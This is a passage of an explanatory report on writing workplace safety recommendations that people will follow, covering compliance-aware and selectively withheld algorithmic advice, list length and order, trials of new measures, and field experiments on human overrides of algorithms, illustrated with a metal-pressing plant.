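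In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri state as a general rule that an adviser should recommend the easier action when the gain from better adherence outweighs the loss of quality. Their theorem also assumes that people follow better advice more readily. If that were always true, the best action would also be the best advice, so the rule is useful only where the assumption fails. It probably fails often in safety, where the better measure tends to be more trouble to carry out.

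McLaughlin and Sinchaisri applied their approach to data from a game in which 490 people drove an electric car along a route and decided where to stop and how much to charge. Some players received exact instructions, such as to stop and charge 45 per cent. Others received a broad rule, such as to charge for this stretch and the next. While the advice lasted, 82 per cent of the choices made with exact instructions came within five minutes of the best possible choice, against 51 per cent with the broad rule. When players drove a map they knew after the advice stopped, the figures were 52 per cent for those who had received exact instructions and 68 per cent for those who had received the broad rule. These figures do not quite measure whether players followed the advice, since a player can obey a broad rule and still charge too much. Even so, an adviser who visits only once should care more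 about what people do after she leaves than while she is there.

The game also showed where advice was worth giving. At the start of the route, a bad choice could lose a player 87 minutes, while near the destination almost any choice was fine. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggest concentrating on points where people do badly on their own and the current advice recovers less than half of the loss, and giving no advice where the choice matters little. They have not tried the redesigned advice on players. There is some field evidence for adapting advice to its users, however. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that in the Alibaba warehouses described earlier, changing the recommended box for orders that workers were likely to repack cut non-adherence by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

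### When a recommendation makes people too cautious

Some advice fails because people follow it too closely. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat a recommendation as a reference point against which people judge outcomes. A manager who runs a press against advice to stop it, and injures someone, is worse off than one who had no advice, because he may face an audit or simply feel worse about the injury.

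In one model, the adviser and the manager each know something that the other does not. The manager can stop a press, which is safe, or run it, which is risky. Stopping a sound press costs c₁ and running a dangerous one costs c₂, so he should run it if the probability of danger is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If he runs a dangerous press after the adviser has said "stop", he bears a further cost d, and the limit falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + d). With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 and d = 5, it falls from 20 to 10 per cent. At a 15 per cent risk he therefore stops the press, although running it would have a lower expected cost for the plant.

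McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the effect with an example in which the adviser and the manager each hold a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The press is dangerous if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The table compares a manager who is not afraid to overrule the adviser with one who never overrules "stop", when either mistake carries a loss of 1.

| What the adviser does | Average loss, unafraid manager | Average loss, manager who never overrules "stop" |
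|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says "stop" in half of cases and "run" in the rest | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Says "stop" or "run", as often as is best for that manager | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Says "stop", "run" or "don't know", as often as is best for that manager | 0.083 | 0.100 |

The simplest kind of advice loses half its benefit when the manager is frightened, because he ignores what he knows whenever he hears "stop". The adviser recovers part of this loss by saying "stop" in a third of cases instead of half. If she can also say "don't know", she says "stop" in only a fifth. "Don't know" helps managers whether or not they are frightened, because they learn from it that the risk is moderate. It helps a frightened manager more because he can still use his own judgement.

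McLaughlin and Spiess prove that an adviser should say "safe" less often as the decision-maker becomes more afraid to overrule that advice, though the proof covers only small amounts of fear and relies on some technical assumptions. They also show that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. If the adviser has a neutral option, the adviser can always ensure that the two together do at least as well as either would alone. The paper is theoretical, but as evidence that such effects exist, they cite Albright's finding that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

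The result assumes that the manager and the adviser agree about the costs of mistakes, apart from the manager's fear of going against written advice. A plant manager under a production target may underestimate the cost of an injury. If the true c₂ is 4 but he acts as if it were 1.5, he will run presses with up to a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous. If fear adds 2.5 to the cost he acts on, his limit returns to the correct 20 per cent. A safety adviser should say "stop" less often to a manager who is already careful, but a less careful manager may need that fear to be careful enough.

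### Learning when to say nothing

Researchers have built programs that learn from data when advice matters and give it only then. Some stay silent when the person will probably refuse the advice, and others when the person is probably already right.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a program that gives no advice when the person is probably right. They asked 1,096 people online to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. Participants first made their own estimate. In one group, the program, trained on 6,250 earlier predictions, controlled whether they saw an algorithm's estimate, and they could then revise their own. Other groups saw the algorithm's estimate every time, at random times or never.

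| | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advised | 0.560 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always advised | 0.578 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Advised when the program judged it useful | 0.622 | 22.9% | 51.4% |

The score is 1 minus the average distance between the estimate and what happened. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of defendants who kept to their terms but whom participants classed as likely violators, and "wrongly cleared" is the share of actual violators whom they missed. The program showed its advice in 37 per cent of cases and chose correctly whether to show it 74 per cent of the time.

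Participants accepted the advice 74 per cent of the time when the program chose the moment to show it, 68 per cent when it appeared at random moments, and 31 per cent when it appeared in every case. Much of the difference between 31 and 74 per cent seems to come from seeing less advice. Showing advice at random moments did not make people more accurate than showing it in every case, but letting the program choose the moment did.

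The last column of the table, which matters most for safety, shows that people with well-timed advice missed the most violators, even though they were the most accurate overall. A safety adviser who cares more about a missed danger than a false alarm should not judge a program like this by its average score. Noti and Chen trained their program to give advice when the algorithm's prediction was closer to the truth than the person's, a rule that treats errors in either direction alike. A safety version would have to count missed dangers more heavily.

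Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, add to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's framework an option to give no advice, and let adherence vary with the situation and the advice. Their program starts by assuming that people will follow all its advice and lowers its estimates when they refuse. To discourage needless advice, they subtract a fixed penalty each time the program gives any. It then gives advice only if doing so, and continuing with the best advice afterwards, would earn at least that much more than giving no further advice.

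Researchers tested the advice program on simulated players of a game like Flappy Bird, in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. The simulated players followed most advice 90 per cent of the time, but the advice to climb fast only 70 per cent. The program learned good advice faster than a general-purpose learning method did. With a penalty of 0.3, in the part of the game that was mostly stars, it gave no advice to a player who was good at collecting them, and among the walls it gave none to a player who was good at avoiding them. Real players might grow tired of the program or come to trust it, which the simulated players could not do.

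TeamRules, the program in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), learns where a person accepts advice and withholds it elsewhere. It did better than competing programs when the person was a poor judge of which advice to accept. When the person accepted all good advice, rejected all bad advice and did not find it a burden to consider, a program that advised on every case did at least as well as TeamRules, and better on three data sets. Withholding advice helps only if people misuse advice or find it a burden. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for showing information to people sorting images and emails, and found that the policy helped more when people followed the advice.

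*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes the situation most like the pressing plant's. In its model, a phone or wearable device tells a building worker to take a break only when the worker's condition has dropped by more than a set amount. The worker obeys with a probability equal to their trust in the system. If false alarms reduce that trust, a worker who gets too many alerts will be more likely to ignore one when they need a break.

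Adherence can also build on itself. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick and Carpenter, 2026) models patients whose past adherence to treatment affects their future adherence. Choosing the best advice for the day was enough for some types of patient. For others, planning ahead made a large difference, and in the worst cases the paper's method fell short of the best possible plan by only a third to a half as much as the next-best method did. Similarly, a plant crew that has managed one weekly test for three months may be readier to take on four more, which is a reason to start with something they will finish.

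These programs learn from hundreds or thousands of decisions, more than an analyst who visits a plant once a year will ever have. But before she recommends each item, she can still ask whether the manager would do it without her advice, and whether he would do it even with her advice.

### The objection to watering advice down

A safety adviser may be uncomfortable recommending a weaker measure because it is more likely to be followed. If the analyst recommends tongs because she doubts that the crew will test the switches, the manager never learns that tongs are second best. He might have met the full requirement if he had read it. An inspector who later finds tongs on every press will record the recommendation as carried out, although the plant is much less safe than it could be. The manager may also learn that delaying gets him easier advice.

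Many people object to choosing less effective advice just because more users will follow it. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked people whether an app should show advice that worked well but that few users would follow, or advice that worked less well but that more would follow. Of the 817 people who passed checks on their attention and understanding, 80.5 per cent preferred the more effective advice. The share was 90 per cent for advice on a route to the airport and 74 per cent for advice on a healthier lifestyle. Some said that the app can control how good its advice is but not who follows it.

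The study supports the objection less than the figure suggests. In one version, 15 per cent of users would follow the effective advice and 90 per cent of those would reach their goal, while 90 per cent would follow the easier advice and 15 per cent of those would reach it. Because about 14 users in 100 would succeed either way, the answers do not show which advice respondents would prefer if the easier one prevented more injuries. Dove and colleagues also assumed that following either piece of advice was better than following neither, which is not true of a guard that nobody tests.

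The analyst can be both candid and cautious. She can state the full recommendation, which is to guard all five presses and test every switch weekly, and then the minimum that the plant must adopt as a whole. That minimum is that no press should have a guard with an untested switch, and any press without a tested guard should have tongs. The manager then knows what full safety requires and which half-measure would be worse than none, and the inspector has a standard to check the plant against.

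The package is better still if the equipment stops people from following only part of it. Suppose the press will not start unless someone has tested its switch in the past week. The package is then worth 10 whenever the manager buys it, ignoring the output lost when a test is late. If the crew would use tongs 60 per cent of the time, recommending tongs is worth 1.8, so the package is the better advice if the chance that the manager buys it is above 18 per cent.

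A manager with a tight budget may treat a stated minimum as all the analyst really wants. If he stops at tongs, the plant has gained 3 and missed 10, but that is still better than guards with untested switches. The analyst can make him less likely to stop there by giving a date for guarding the first press, and by asking him to explain in writing if that date is missed.

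## Writing, ordering and trying out recommendations

The analyst has decided that her main advice will be a guard and a weekly switch test on every press, and tongs wherever a press has no tested guard. She also noticed worn floor markings, an out-of-date first-aid box and a procedure manual that nobody has opened for years, so her report could easily run to thirty items. She still has to decide how many to send, how to word them, what to put first, and whether to ask for a trial.

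### How many to send

English hospitals receive far more safety advice than they can act on. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, can recommend changes but cannot order them. HSSIB's *Recommendations but no action*, a 2024 report written with other national health bodies, describes hospital trusts that had received hundreds of recommendations, some of them repetitive or contradictory. NHS England's register of national recommendations on maternity and newborn care lists 708. One maternity leader had 903 to carry out in a single trust, according to THIS Institute's *Mary Dixon-Woods calls for fresh thinking on patient safety at APPG event*. No single adviser accounts for these totals. HSSIB, for example, made only 56 recommendations in roughly two years from April 2024, according to its *Building a safer future for patients*.

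Trusts said they concentrated on recommendations addressed directly to them and on immediate dangers. Many felt unable to reject the rest, because refusing something labelled as a safety improvement could make them look defensive. A recommendation can therefore go unimplemented for years without anyone rejecting it. The report is based on workshops and discussions, so it shows what people in the health service think goes wrong but does not measure how far adoption falls as the number of recommendations rises.

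*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service that uses predictions to decide whom to flag for help. If it flags more people than it can serve, those who would benefit least can take places from those who would benefit most. A long list of recommendations can fail in the same way. Suppose the plant's maintenance crew has time for three jobs this quarter, and the analyst has twelve recommendations, three worth 10 units of safety each and nine worth 1. If she sends all twelve and the manager picks three at random, the plant gains 9.75 units on average. If he picks the three easiest, and they are all minor, it gains 3. If she sends only the three most valuable, it gains 30. The full list would do no harm if the manager could tell which items matter most, but he probably needs the analyst to tell him that.

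The energy audits described earlier suggest that longer lists do less harm. Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms*, analysed over 100,000 recommendations to more than 13,000 firms, or seven or eight per firm. Firms were no less likely to adopt a given recommendation when it came in a longer list. But each extra item reduced the share of the possible savings that firms captured by about 1 per cent, apparently because firms with more to choose from tended to choose smaller projects. Cutting a list from eight items to six therefore probably achieves little, though no firm in the study received hundreds of recommendations.

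The analyst may worry that a hazard she leaves out will later injure someone. She can put the floor markings and the first-aid box on a separate list of repairs for the maintenance supervisor, who can deal with them without asking anyone. The main list then contains only items that need a decision from someone senior.

### Wording them

*Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* (Macrae, 2025) sets out eight problems with safety recommendations in healthcare and a matching principle for each. The last column of this table applies the principles to the pressing plant.

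| Problem | What goes wrong | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Recipients get more advice than they can handle | Send only the items that deal with the largest risks |
| Rigour | Weak evidence directs effort to things that hardly matter | Explain how each item follows from what she saw, and drop any she can't explain |
| Specificity | Vague advice scatters effort, and very narrow advice fixes one detail | Name the hazard, and give as much detail as the size of the job needs |
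| Integration | Advice ignores other recommendations and work already under way | Read the insurer's and inspector's last reports, and back their advice instead of repeating it |
| Improvement | A ready-made answer stops people from working out one that suits them | State what any solution must achieve |
| Management | Outside advice displaces the plant's own management of safety | Have the plant's own staff run the tests and review the results |
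| Compliance | Instructions that read like orders produce box-ticking | Ask for a change to the press, which nobody can fake on a form |
| Accountability | Nobody in particular has to make the change | Name one person and one date for each item |

Two of the remedies conflict, because an adviser who gives enough detail to be clear may leave the recipient nothing to work out. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch told HSSIB's working group that in the 1980s and 1990s it issued hundreds of recommendations, many of which specified exactly what organisations should do. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants and leaves the solution to the recipient, who often knows more about the options. It also doesn't repeat a rejected recommendation unless it has new evidence.

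Open wording can be too vague to act on. In the focus groups reported in *Barriers and facilitators for the implementation of medication safety recommendations*, people said that unclear phrasing left them unsure what action to take and who should take it. The answer is probably to leave the method open but specify the outcome, the person responsible and the date. For example, a warning sign could satisfy "Improve guarding" but not "Nobody can reach into a moving press", which still lets the manager choose between makes of guard.

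Investigators often grade recommendations by how much they rely on people changing their behaviour. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* uses a scale that rates equipment changes as strong, policy changes as medium and training as weak. *From safety science to operational reality* reports that most of the recommendations HSSIB's predecessor published in 2021 and 2022 were of the weak types. It also cites evidence that investigators soften their advice when they expect resistance to anything expensive. But Dixon-Woods argues that the scale undervalues training where safety depends on expertise. The pressing plant needs training as well as a switch that stops the press, because the switch is a strong measure only if someone knows how to test it.

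HSSIB's report also found that advisers rarely cost their recommendations, so recipients tend to act first on those they already have money for. HSSIB itself does no cost-benefit analysis. Costing is difficult when advisers leave the solution open, because the cost depends on which solution the recipient picks, but the analyst can price one acceptable guard as an example. NHS England's drafting checklist, which the report reproduces, adds that a recommendation needing new money should go to whoever provides funds, which at the plant is the finance director.

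The working group strongly agreed that advisers should involve recipients in the drafting. Recipients can say whether they have the power to make the change, what they have already tried and what is realistic. Health staff interviewed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* said that recommendations were harder to apply when their writers had not consulted the relevant clinicians. Consultation can turn into bargaining, so the analyst should be willing to negotiate over methods and dates, but not over whether the presses are dangerous.

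### What to put first

In the energy audits, plants adopted just over 50 per cent of the recommendations at the top of the list and about 40 per cent of those at the bottom. This may be only because auditors put their best ideas first. Muthulingam and colleagues asked eight of the university centres that ran the audits how they ordered their lists. Three had no rule, three put the largest savings first, one put the fastest payback first and one grouped projects by technology. The centres with a rule sometimes broke it. None of them expected the order to make any difference.

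The researchers separated the effect of a project's place on the list from the effect of its quality in three ways. First, they compared projects with similar costs, savings and technology, allowing for the firm's size, its industry and the centre that did the audit. Moving a project one place down the list cut its chance of adoption by about 1 percentage point, the same effect as raising its cost by $3,337, or 17 per cent of the average.

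Auditors may still have known something about a project that was missing from the records, so the researchers looked for factors that would affect a project's place in the list but not its appeal to the firm. They used the project's position in the manual of codes that auditors use to file recommendations, and how often the centre made that recommendation, since auditors may list familiar projects in a familiar order. When the researchers used only the differences in position that these two measures predicted, the drop per place grew to 5.5 points.

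That result is odd, because the correction should have made the effect smaller if auditors had been putting their best projects first. Either auditors tended to put good projects later, or the two measures influence adoption in some other way. Muthulingam and colleagues think the true effect lies between the two estimates, but an adviser would be safer planning on the smaller one.

Their remaining test is easier to trust. Some firms received two recommendations that had the same detailed code and so were almost identical technically. Even when the later one cost less and saved more, firms were more likely to adopt the earlier one.

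Firms may have been working down their lists and not yet reached the bottom when the auditors telephoned. The researchers reply that these firms would still be following the order of the list instead of the merits of each recommendation. That is true, but adopting a recommendation late is much better than refusing it, although an operator could lose a hand before a press guard is fitted.

Among the few orderings that the researchers could compare, putting the fastest payback first worked best. Firms with such lists saved 8.1 per cent less than the most they could have for the money they spent, compared with 11.5 per cent less for other firms. Only 207 audits happened to follow that order. Firms whose lists began with the projects needing the most attention from managers did worse than others.

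List order mattered less when the projects had very different payback periods. Firms probably relied on order when they could not easily tell the projects apart. The analyst can make her recommendations easier to compare by stating next to each one the injury it would prevent and its cost.

### Fitting advice to existing routines

A city that already sends a yearly tax reminder has staff to print and post it, so changing the wording is a small job compared with setting up a routine for a new letter. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) measures how much this difference affects adoption. It follows up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines, sent others the usual one, and compared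 how many paid.

These cities had good reason to adopt what worked, since they had volunteered for the trials, their staff had helped to design the changes, and their lawyers had cleared them. Two to six years later, the researchers asked each city department whether it had used the new version after the trial, and got answers for all 73 trials. The cities had adopted 20 of the changes, or 27 per cent, a lower rate than the energy auditors recorded.

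The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 25 per cent of the changes that had done no good or had done harm, 25 per cent of those with a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and 30 per cent of those with a statistically significant gain. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third to 38 per cent in the top third, but that difference could be due to chance. Cities where the original contact still worked in the same department adopted 33 per cent of the changes, against 19 per cent elsewhere, but this difference was not quite significant either.

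Adoption did depend on whether the city had already been sending the letter or message before the trial. Cities adopted the change in 14 of the 21 trials (67 per cent) that altered an existing communication, and in 6 of the 52 (12 per cent) that introduced a new one. Researchers and officials who tried to predict the results expected a gap of only 11 percentage points.

The cost of materials cannot be the main reason for the gap, even though the budget already covers an existing letter. DellaVigna and colleagues compared paper with emails, text messages and other online communications, which cost almost nothing to send, and found nearly the same gap for both. The gap also doesn't seem to exist because better-run cities send more letters, since it was just as large between trials within the same city.

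They attribute it to organisational inertia, and describe adoption as a decision about whether to send anything, followed by a decision about what to say. An existing letter has already passed the first decision. If this account is right, cities that dropped a new communication should have sent nothing at all, and cities that kept sending something should have paid attention to the evidence. Both were true. Whenever a city failed to adopt a new communication, it had stopped sending it. Among existing communications, cities adopted 90 per cent of the changes with a statistically significant gain and 45 per cent of the others.

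The researchers then asked city officials what would help them to adopt a successful change. Officials ranked priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One said that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs and was dropped unless a manager expected it.

Nobody assigned trials at random to old or new letters, and only 21 used old ones, so something else may explain part of the gap. Letters are also much easier to change than machinery. Still, the gap is very large, and the researchers cite similar evidence from aid projects, which were three times as likely to reach a wide public if they used an existing distribution network.

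The pressing plant already checks its fire doors every week. Adding the switch test to that check avoids the need for a separate form, time slot and person to remember it. But the crew sometimes skips the fire-door check, and would then skip the switch test too, so the analyst still needs a press that won't start without a recent test.

Advice also fits better when it uses what the people following it already know. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports an experiment at a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were generally reluctant to take an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once it took account of their forecasts. The analyst might ask the crew which day suits the test and who should do it.

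### Asking for a trial

People sometimes reject a measure because they have only used it where the results were bound to be poor. Cao, Hu and colleagues found an example in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. Sales staff at a Chinese online education company booked trial lessons for prospective pupils and could let an algorithm choose the teacher. They did so for only about a fifth of bookings, often for pupils who were unlikely to sign up.

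Because staff distrusted the algorithm, they used it to choose teachers for the poor prospects and chose teachers themselves for the good ones. Few of the poor prospects bought lessons, whoever chose the teacher, so the algorithm seemed to perform badly. Staff therefore kept their low opinion of it and went on giving it poor prospects.

For three weeks in mid-2019 the company required 59 of its staff to use the algorithm for every booking, barred 53 from using it and let another 59 choose. In the month afterwards, the staff who had been required to use it did so for 15.8 percentage points more of their bookings than they would have otherwise. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* gives the increase as "almost 16%", which understates it, because a rise of 15.8 points from about 21 per cent of bookings is an increase of roughly three-quarters. Staff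 also used the algorithm more for good prospects.

Among staff who had to use the algorithm for three weeks, those whose sales improved most in that time used it most afterwards. The researchers found no such pattern among staff who had been free to choose. Habit would have led everyone who had to use it to continue to much the same extent, and the researchers conclude that these staff had learned how well it worked. Sales did not rise significantly while its use was compulsory, so staff probably learned that it matched their own results with less effort.

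Thirty of the 171 staff left during the experiment, but the proportions were similar in all three groups, so departures probably don't explain the result. The experiment covered only one company, where sales staff soon find out whether a pupil has bought lessons. Cao also warns in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that compulsion can increase resistance if staff do not know the reason for it.

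Something similar could happen with press guards. If the crew swings the guard aside for rush orders and uses it only for awkward jobs that were always slow, the guard will seem to slow the press down. The analyst can't make anyone use it, but she can ask the manager to order a trial in which the crew uses the guard on every job for a fixed number of weeks. The trial would correct a mistaken belief about output, though not one about injuries.

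### How trials go wrong

The easiest place to hold a trial is often the least informative. DellaVigna and colleagues note that a study of policy experiments in China probably overstates the benefits because of how the government chose the places and the special effort local politicians made. A manager who wants the trial to go smoothly will offer his newest press and best crew, and one who wants it to fail may do the opposite. The analyst can ask for the press with the most near misses, or toss a coin to choose between two.

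A trial can also be too short. Suppose a press's weekly output varies independently from week to week, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its long-run average. The manager agrees to keep the guard unless average output falls by more than 5 per cent. Over six weeks, average output has a standard deviation of 10/√6, or about 4 per cent, so even a guard with no effect on output would fail the test about one time in nine. Over twelve weeks, it would fail about one time in 24.

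Many trials end with no decision about what happens next. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the English health service, built a tool that put 21 recommendations for emergency departments on a single screen. Ten trusts tried it after its launch in October 2023 and reported that it saved time and led to useful discussions. A year later, HSSIB reported only that NHS Resolution would be "exploring the opportunity" to expand it. Most of the cities' new letters stopped with the trial. The analyst should get the finance director to agree in advance on the decision date, the result that would count as success and the budget for the remaining guards.

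Finally, someone may count a trial as adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues counted a change as adopted only if the city used it after the trial had ended. If they had counted trials, the adoption rate would have been 100 per cent instead of 27, because every change had been tried. The plant should record a trial on one press as one press out of five, with a date for deciding on the other four.

### A list before and after redrafting

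Here is a first draft of the analyst's list, with what she does to each item.

| First draft | Weakness | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Remind operators to keep their hands clear | Relies on memory, on every stroke of the press | Drops it, since a guard does the same job better |
| Consider improving guards where practicable | Nobody could say whether it had been done | Rewrites it as item 1 |
| Ensure regular testing of switches | The manager could buy guards and skip this | Makes it part of item 1 |
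| Review the procedure manual | A review can end without any change | Drops it |
| Provide tongs | Looks like an alternative to guards | Rewrites it as item 2 |
| Repaint floor markings and restock first-aid box | Needs no decision from the manager | Sends it to the maintenance supervisor |
| Guard the other presses when funds allow | Has no date and no named funder | Rewrites it as item 3 |

The redrafted list begins with the hazard and the standard. Operators can reach into a moving press. Full protection means a tested guard on all five presses, and no press should run with a guard whose switch nobody has tested in the past week. Three recommendations follow:

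1. **Plant manager, by 1 March:** fit press 3, which has had the most near misses, with a guard and a switch that stops the press from starting unless someone has tested it in the past seven days. Add the test to the weekly fire-door check. Keep the guard on for every job for twelve weeks. The guard and switch cost $2,400, plus wiring.
2. **Plant manager, by 1 February:** give operators tongs for every press without a tested guard, until that press has one.
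3. **Finance director, by 15 June:** approve $9,600, plus wiring, for guards and switches on the other four presses, unless output on press 3 has fallen by more than 5 per cent. If it has, say in writing how the plant will protect those operators instead.

The tongs are cheaper and come earlier, so they would be first in the energy auditors' best order. The analyst puts the guard first because she is afraid that the manager will stop at tongs. In a list of three, the order may make a difference of only a point or two, so she needn't spend long on it.

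Before sending the list, she shows it to the manager. If he says press 3 is busy with a large order until April, she can move the date. If he asks to take the guard off for rush jobs during the trial, she should refuse, because then neither of them would learn how the guard affects output when the plant is busy.

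## Allowing overrides and noticing too much deference

In the fourth week of the trial on press 3, an operator tells the plant manager that one long part catches on the new guard. He asks the manager to bypass the guard's switch so he can run that part unguarded, using tongs. The analyst has already refused to make exceptions for rush orders, but this request may deserve a different answer. If the part does jam, operators will reach in to free it, and the guard will have made that job more dangerous. But the operator may just find the guard slow and be offering a more convincing excuse than a rush order.

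Overrides let staff use knowledge the adviser lacks, but they also let staff's biases and the pressure they are under affect decisions. Refusing every override would exclude that knowledge along with the biases and pressure. The analyst can't refuse them herself, but the manager will ask what she thinks, so she needs a way to judge whether overrides help.

### Testing whether overrides help

Comparing cases where people overrode the advice with cases where they followed it is usually misleading, because people choose which cases to override. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company with hundreds of presses has near misses on 6 in 100 jobs that crews run against advice, and on 2 in 100 that they run as advised. Overriding seems to triple the risk. But crews ask for overrides mainly on awkward jobs, and they would have had near misses on 8 in 100 of those if they had followed the advice,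 so overriding made those jobs safer.

Nobody can observe the 8, because all of those jobs went against the advice. The company could estimate it by tossing a coin to decide each override request, then comparing the jobs where it agreed with those where it refused. Because the choice is random, the two sets of jobs would be equally awkward on average. Assigning requests to supervisors by rota would work nearly as well, as long as nobody can steer awkward jobs to a lenient supervisor.

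The company could also toss the coin once for each supervisor or plant instead of for each request. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sorts experiments by this choice and by whether the researchers measured how effects changed as people kept using the algorithm. A toss for each request gives the most comparisons, but a crew that loses three tosses in a row may stop making requests.

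The car-parts retailer mentioned earlier ran such a test store by store. Its program flagged slow-selling parts for removal from the shelves, and the merchants often wanted to keep them. For 12 months, the retailer carried out the merchants' overrides on more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others picked at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports that profit was 5.77 per cent lower in the stores that carried out the overrides. The overrides raised profit by more than 23 per cent on growth-stage products, but most of the range was mature or declining.

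The merchants' advantage with new products probably came from talking with parts makers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, so the retailer has few sales to learn from. But the dealers buy from the parts makers, and Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that merchants and parts makers often discuss who is buying what. The program had no access to those conversations.

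In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecast before a program used it to set stock levels. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that profit was 4.92 per cent higher than when the program worked without them. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that merchants do better with forecasts than with final decisions, but it is a good reason to try asking staff for facts before asking them for decisions. The operator at press 3 knows where the part catches, and that may call for a wider guard instead of no guard.

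Real knowledge does not guarantee a better result. Kesavan and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Let ε be the program's error and η the change the merchant makes. The variance of the error after the change is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Every change adds var(η), which is never negative, so the forecast gets steadier only if the changes offset the program's errors enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). At the chain, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. A merchant who was right about the direction but changed the forecast by far too much could fail this condition.

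The gains were also uneven. Merchants changed the forecasts for most products, but 66 per cent of the net gain came from the tenth of products with the highest margins, and nearly all the rest came from the next tenth. In some of the low-margin groups the changes lost money. The merchants might have done better to review only the fifth of products with the highest margins.

### Sorting overrides in advance

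At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and specialist managers can lower them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company estimated how each price cut would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price, then secretly blocked some of the cuts.

The first experiment covered only the half of the cuts that looked worst on this estimate. Blocking them for 15 days, in randomly chosen groups of products, lowered revenue by 60 per cent and raised profit by 237 per cent. In the second, the company blocked every cut on a random selection of its range for 13 days, and overall profit on the affected products did not change detectably. Profit fell where the blocked cuts had looked better than the median and seems to have risen for the rest, although the increase could be chance.

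One cause of the bad cuts was that managers had too many prices to set, so they gave a product the same discount in every country even though demand differed. The experiments were short, and a price that earns more over a fortnight may leave more stock unsold at the end of the season. Still, the results suggest that an organisation can refuse the least promising overrides and allow the rest.

Without such an estimate, it is harder to say which overrides are promising. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by Choi, Forker and colleagues, describes managers at a car-parts retailer who overrode 48 per cent of stocking recommendations in one product category. About four in five of these overrides, or 38 per cent of all decisions, were probably mistakes. The managers' judgement helped with new products and with products whose demand was volatile.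 In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) found nearly the opposite in a field experiment on about 1,888 retail products, where people improved long-range forecasts with low uncertainty the most.

So "trust staff when things are uncertain" is not a safe rule. It is probably better to ask whether staff have a source of information that the adviser lacks. A summary of the car-parts study, published by AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy body that sponsored it, supports this. The value of an override depended on whether the analyst could obtain varied information that the program could not use, and analysts who specialised in stocking decisions made worse ones than generalists did.

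The study also shows how pressure affects overrides. Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with cash and suspected that the program was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the program no more often for these owners than for the company's own stores. But 37 per cent of the overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, against 7 per cent for company stores, and these decisions tended to be worse. Counting overrides would not have revealed this. The direction of overrides matters at the pressing plant too. If nearly every override keeps a press running, and most of them happen in the last week of the month, pressure from the sales department is a more likely cause than a problem with the guard.

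### Overrides that come from habit

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, gave its country managers a program that recommended price cuts during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, the program raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. When Zara extended it to other countries, managers were free to overrule it and often did. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the program 61.0 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent of the time where franchisees owned them. When managers overruled it, they typically cut a price it had recommended leaving alone.

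Before the program arrived, managers had cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They had also cut prices to merge two groups of products, which left them with fewer prices to set. The program aimed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Its screen still prominently showed stock levels and sales speed, as the old reports had. Managers were about 1 percentage point more likely to override the program's advice for each extra week a product would take to sell out.

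Each extra price category made managers 2.6 points more likely to depart from the advice in countries where Zara owned the stores, but about 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers were leaving the harder problems to the program. Managers for the Zara-owned stores all worked at headquarters, where colleagues could see them, and may have wanted to prove themselves. This explanation is a guess, but the difference is a reason not to assume that busy people always defer or always resist.

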